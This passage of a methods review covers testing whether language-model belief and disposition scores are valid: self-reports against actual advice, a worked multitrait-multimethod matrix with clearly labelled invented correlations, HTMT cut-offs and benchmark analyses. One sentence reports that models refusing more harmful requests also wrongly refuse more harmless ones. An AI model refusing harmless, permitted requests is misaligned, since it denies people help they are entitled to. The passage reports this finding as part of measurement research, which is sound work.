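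Earlier answers can also inflate the agreement among items. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a survey about shopping on Amazon and concluded that the responses generally met the standards for convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. To get varied responses, they began each run with a random answer to a random question, and the model saw all earlier answers as it continued. A model that answers consistently will then follow a high or low first answer with similar ones, and the items will correlate even if it has no attitude to Amazon. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every item separately. Li and colleagues' evidence for predictive validity is also only that some survey answers predicted others.

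### Stated principles and actual advice

Contreras matched his everyday requests to broad traits, not to individual statements, so a defender of questionnaires could say that the behaviour was too loosely related to the self-descriptions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched requests to individual statements. They started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned 155 of them into principles for giving advice, for instance that people who are upset with someone should try to see that person's side. For each principle, a language model wrote 16 requests for advice, each with two possible actions, one that follows the principle and one that goes against it. After three people checked every request, 2,262 remained.

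The 25 models rated their agreement with the principles and then answered the requests in their own words, having been told to recommend one action in each answer. Another model identified which action each answer recommended, and its choice matched the researchers' in all 100 answers they checked.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with advice only on requests where fewer than 70 per cent of human annotators agreed, because a sensible adviser may depart from a general principle when one action is clearly better. This excluded a request in which a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the annotators preferred waiting, while the model Grok 4 recommended booking.

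Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these cases. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to any particular share of dilemmas. Someone who generally favours thinking before acting could still advise acting in most of a set of cases where delay is harmful. Comparing the models' rankings on self-report and advice avoids this problem, since they all faced the same requests. The self-reports still often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice.

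These principles are closer to beliefs than the traits in Contreras's questionnaire, because a model can believe that people should think before they act. Researchers could use the same data to test more directly whether a single model's ratings reflect what it believes about good advice. If they do, the model should follow the principles it rates highest more often than those it rates lowest, after allowing for how often other models choose the same actions.

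## Convergence and discrimination in one study: a design worked through

None of the belief measures examined so far has good evidence of every kind.

| Measure | Agreement with repeats or other methods | Separation from rival constructs | Prediction of other behaviour | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Repeats vary by about 0.10; bets often disagree | Partly tested for obedience | Diagnoses held extra information, usually a little | Not tested |
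| Smolin and Wilder's z | Strong in capable models, but prompts are similar | Not compared with a formula that sees only the case | Good on new framings and domains | Not tested |
| Truth probes | Depends on layer and training data | Eight probes each failed a test; a retrained one passed all three | Edits change true-or-false verdicts | Good on most implanted facts, worse on hidden beliefs |
| MASK's neutral answers | Consistency required; 84% match with GPT-4o's own reports | Obedience partly excluded, accuracy not | Not tested | Not tested |
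| Belief tests for implanted facts | Mostly agree; conflict over gravity | Pretence partly excluded, prominence not | Forecast about later training failed | Passed for most facts |
| Schema Coherence Inventory | Agrees poorly with self-ratings | Topic and tone partly excluded | "I don't know" as predicted, others mixed | Trained belief rose in all ten models |

The column on rival constructs is the weakest, because few of these studies measured a rival in the same way as the belief. Benchmarks have a similar gap. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They found that 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, but this count includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar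 phenomena, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

### Nine scores instead of one

Psychologists have a design that tests agreement and separation together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the premise that every score reflects both a construct and a method, so two scores can agree because they share either one. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated one another, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's overall opinion of a classmate probably shaped both ratings.

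Campbell and Fiske propose measuring several constructs by several methods and correlating every score with every other. For a belief measure, the constructs could be the model's belief, its estimate of popular opinion, and a stance the prompt assigns to a fictional character.

| Construct | 1. Stated probability | 2. Decisions | 3. Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (B) | How probable is the claim? | Advice to a client who profits from getting the facts right | Trained on settled facts |
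| Popular opinion (P) | How probable is it that most people accept the claim? | Advice to a quiz contestant who must match most people's answer | Trained on survey majorities |
| Instructed stance (S) | How probable would the character call the claim? | Advice to an actor who must behave as the character would | Trained on assigned stances |

The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether the card in each prompt describes the character as accepting the claim. A model asked about the facts should ignore the card, but an obedient model may let it influence the answer. The coin toss makes the stance unrelated to belief and popular opinion, so the researcher knows that its correct correlation with both is zero.

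The correlations below are invented and contain no sampling error. Each is across claims within one model. Reliabilities are in brackets, and bold type marks correlations between two methods of measuring the same construct.

| | B1 | P1 | S1 | B2 | P2 | S2 | B3 | P3 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| P1 | 0.41 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| S1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
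| B2 | **0.68** | 0.27 | 0.00 | (0.75) | | | | | |
| P2 | 0.27 | **0.68** | 0.00 | 0.32 | (0.75) | | | | |
| S2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.68** | 0.06 | 0.06 | (0.75) | | | |
| B3 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.00 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.00 | (0.85) | | |
| P3 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.00 | 0.22 | **0.56** | 0.00 | 0.36 | (0.85) | |
| S3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.60** | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.56** | 0.16 | 0.16 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons, and here the belief scores pass them all:

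1. Different methods of measuring belief should agree substantially. They correlate at 0.68, 0.60 and 0.56.
2. Each of these values should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. The highest of those is 0.27.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The highest of those is 0.41, between stated belief and stated popular opinion.
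4. The constructs should be related in the same way whatever the method. Belief and popular opinion overlap in every part of the matrix, and the stance has little or no correlation with either.

The matrix also shows how much using the same method adds to a correlation. Belief and popular opinion correlate at 0.41 when the model states both as probabilities, but at only 0.27 when one score is a stated probability and the other comes from decisions.

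Real data seldom look this good. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third comparison was probably typical of research on individual differences. In one study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 variables. Only one variable passed the second comparison, and none passed the third.

### The same agreement without belief

Suppose instead that the decision prompts tell the model to write an estimate before deciding, and that the model gives high estimates to claims worded like a textbook, regardless of whose view the question asks about. The two text-based methods then share a source of error that does not affect the probe. The next table compares the correlations of the stated belief score (B1) in the original matrix with those in this second invented one.

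| Correlation of stated belief with | Belief reading survives | Shared method explains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, from decisions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Belief, from the probe | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Popular opinion, from decisions | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Instructed stance, from decisions | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Popular opinion, stated | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Instructed stance, stated | 0.12 | 0.62 |

A researcher who measured only belief, and only by text, would find a correlation of 0.68 in both versions and might call it convergent evidence. The stance shows how the versions differ. A coin toss decided the stance, so its correlation of 0.56 with stated belief can only come from the methods. If the methods add the same amount to every construct, only 0.12 of the 0.68 is due to belief. The text scores still pass the second and third comparisons, but by only 0.07 and 0.01, so a researcher should decide beforehand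 how large a margin to require.

Without a randomly assigned construct, the same numbers would be ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske discuss an experiment on animals' hunger, thirst and sex drives in which different drives correlated at 0.31 to 0.43 even when the apparatus differed. They could not tell whether the drives were related or the two kinds of apparatus had something in common. In the belief study, if the correlations with popular opinion were high and those with the stance stayed near zero, the more likely explanation would be that the "belief" scores partly measure popular opinion.

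Shared methods have a large effect on how similarly benchmarks rank models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, then tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. The coefficient for format was about twice the coefficient for concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted similarity.

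The bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure the wrong concept. It asks questions such as which of two gym-goers, Maria or John, is strong, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model can fail because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which could raise correlations between benchmarks for different concepts. Still, the benchmarks did distinguish some concepts. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones, so benchmarks for the two kinds of refusal ranked models in nearly opposite orders.

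A belief study should therefore vary the scoring as well as the questions. If one language model judges the decisions, explanations and plans, its scoring tendencies affect all three, so the measures share a method. In the design above, a program can score the decisions by checking which option the model under study chose.

### Unreliability and the 0.85 cut-off

A noisy method can seem to disagree with a better one. As a formula, the correction for unreliability applied to Contreras's questionnaire is

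corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For stated belief and decisions, this gives 0.68 / √(0.90 × 0.75), or 0.83. But the correction treats everything that repeats as signal, including a stable response habit. In the second version, it raises the false correlation between belief and stance from 0.56 to 0.68. The reliabilities should come from fresh conversations with reworded claims. If the model can see its earlier answers, it may copy them and appear more reliable than it is, which would make the correction too small.

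The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares agreement between different constructs with agreement within each construct. Applied to this matrix, using only correlations between different methods, it is

HTMT = mean r between B and P / √(mean r within B × mean r within P)

In the first version, the correlations between belief and popular opinion are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22, each occurring twice, with a mean of 0.243. The mean correlation within belief is 0.613, the same as within popular opinion. The ratio is therefore 0.243 / 0.613, or 0.40. Like the corrected correlation, it estimates how strongly the two constructs themselves are related. A value near 1 means the scores don't distinguish between them.

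Many researchers accept two constructs as distinct if the ratio is below 0.85. Others allow 0.90, and some only require a confidence interval that excludes 1. All three rules are meant to detect constructs that are practically identical, which is a lenient standard for a belief measure. With only the two text methods in the second version, the ratio for belief and popular opinion is 0.61 / 0.68, or 0.90, which fails the 0.85 rule. For belief and the instructed stance, it is 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82, which passes even though the correct value is zero. The ratio can also be biased when some methods reflect a construct more strongly than others, and *HTMT2* proposes an improved version.

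A comparison group makes the cut-off more informative. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer a 68-item work survey as those employees would. Among the employees, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales had a ratio above 0.85, although most of the questionnaires were well established, so exceeding 0.85 doesn't by itself show that a measure is useless. But the models exceeded it on an average of 67 per cent of pairs, and only one model did as well as the employees.

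Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that models reduce a detailed profile to one general direction, such as "hardworking", or keep choosing the same point on the scale. They calculated the ratios only for surveys given in a single prompt, so earlier answers may also have influenced later ones. The audit tests how well models imitate people, not what the models believe, but a belief questionnaire given in one prompt would have the same problem.

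### Claims on which belief, truth and popularity differ

The matrix has no row for factual accuracy because the researcher can look up whether each claim is true and control for truth through her choice of claims. A claim can be true or false, believed or not believed by the model, and accepted or not accepted by most people, which gives eight combinations. With 240 claims, 30 for each combination, the three properties would be uncorrelated with one another. A score that followed only truth would then have no correlation with belief.

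Truth and popularity are fairly easy to separate. Reno lies west of Los Angeles, for example, but many people would guess that it lies to the east. Belief is harder to separate from either because the researcher needs to know what the model believes before she has a validated measure. The training design from the section on implanted facts partly solves this problem. A coin toss decides which version of a claim the model reads about, so the model's training is independent of truth and popularity. As before, the researcher should include the failed implants in the analysis.

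The number of documents needed limits how many claims can be implanted. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact. At that rate, 240 claims would require 9.6 million documents, and 40 would require 1.6 million. A realistic study might therefore implant 40 claims and use 200 ordinary ones, chosen so that truth and popularity differ. The implanted claims would test whether the score follows belief rather than truth, and the ordinary ones would help show whether the result depends on the special training. Neither set represents what people usually ask a model, so the researcher would need a random sample of everyday claims to estimate how well the score works in normal use.

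### Propositions or models as the unit

The correlations in the matrix are calculated across claims within one model, so they test whether a score separates what that model believes from what it doesn't. Contreras's correlations were calculated across models, which suits testing whether a score can rank models. A measure could separate beliefs well within each model but rank models badly, for instance if one model used only the top half of the probability scale.

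The choice has a large effect on precision. If a study finds a correlation of 0.50 across 240 independent claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.59. Across 25 models, it runs from about 0.13 to 0.75, and asking each model more questions would narrow it only by reducing noise in the scores. Repeating a claim likewise doesn't increase the number of independent claims. Related claims and related models also can't be treated as fully independent. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models.

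Comparisons across models also have to deal with size. Kearns's factor analysis, mentioned in the opening section, produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

benchmark score = loading × capability + error

The full model has five capabilities and transforms the scores so that their relation to capability can level off near the top and bottom. Kearns fitted it to 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The largest factor explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance in the standard analysis, while the two largest factors in the full model explained 41 and 36 per cent. The full model did better on two indices that weigh fit against complexity.

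However, adding size may not be what broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its two largest factors explained 41 and 37 per cent. The test on held-out tasks was also inconclusive. The structured model had a lower average squared error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.637). Researchers who compare belief scores across models should therefore report results with and without an adjustment for size, and not assume that the adjustment has removed the influence of size.

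### Limits fixed in advance

Anyone who sees a matrix first can usually find a reason why its worst number doesn't matter. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, propose writing each prediction as an inequality. For a candidate score m, a related quantity Z and a quantity W that should be distinct from it, the predictions might be

correlation of m with Z ≥ c

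|correlation of m with W| ≤ d

(mean of m in group 1 − mean of m in group 0) / standard deviation of m ≥ δ

The researcher chooses the limits c, d and δ from theory or earlier evidence and reports the slack, which is how far each result falls inside or outside its limit. Suppose she requires a correlation of at least 0.40 between any two methods of measuring belief, and at most 0.15 between stated belief and the stance as measured by decisions. In the first version of the matrix, the lowest correlation between belief methods is 0.56 and the correlation with the stance is zero, so both predictions hold, with slack of 0.16 and 0.15. In the second, these correlations are 0.25 and 0.56, so both predictions fail, by 0.15 and 0.41.

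The plan also has to specify the prompts, probe layers and scoring rules. Dell and Rambachan warn that when measures are easy to make, researchers can search through many of them until one gives the desired result. This is easy with language models because a new prompt takes a minute to write. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė completed their analysis plan before they queried any model and listed the two analyses they added later, which shows that the precaution is practical.

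Each of the nine scores should come from its own conversation, for the reason Kocielnik and colleagues' results showed. A researcher who wants to know what the model believed in one particular conversation can't use new ones. She could make nine copies of that conversation and ask one question in each, but the scores would share all the earlier text.

### An outcome outside the matrix

Finally, the belief score should predict behaviour that was not used to build the matrix. For example, the model could plan a delivery route or write a program that works only if the claim is true, while software records what it does. The task should depend on little besides the claim, unlike Jose and Stastny's forecast about later training, which had several other premises.

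The researcher also needs to know how well she could predict the behaviour without the belief score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared their 37 models with a statistical generator that used no language model and was fitted to other employees' answers. On a scale of similarity to the real survey data, the generator scored 0.82, the best model 0.81, and the imitated employees' own answers 0.89. Without the generator's score, readers might have taken 0.81 as evidence that the model understood the people it was imitating.

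For a belief study, the baseline could combine the claim's wording, its popularity, the assigned stance and a different model's stated probabilities. Suppose this baseline correctly predicts 70 per cent of the choices in the new tasks. If adding the belief score raises accuracy to 84 per cent, the score contains information about this particular model that the rival explanations don't provide. If accuracy rises only to 71 per cent, there is little reason to use the score to predict what the model will do, even if the matrix passed all four comparisons.
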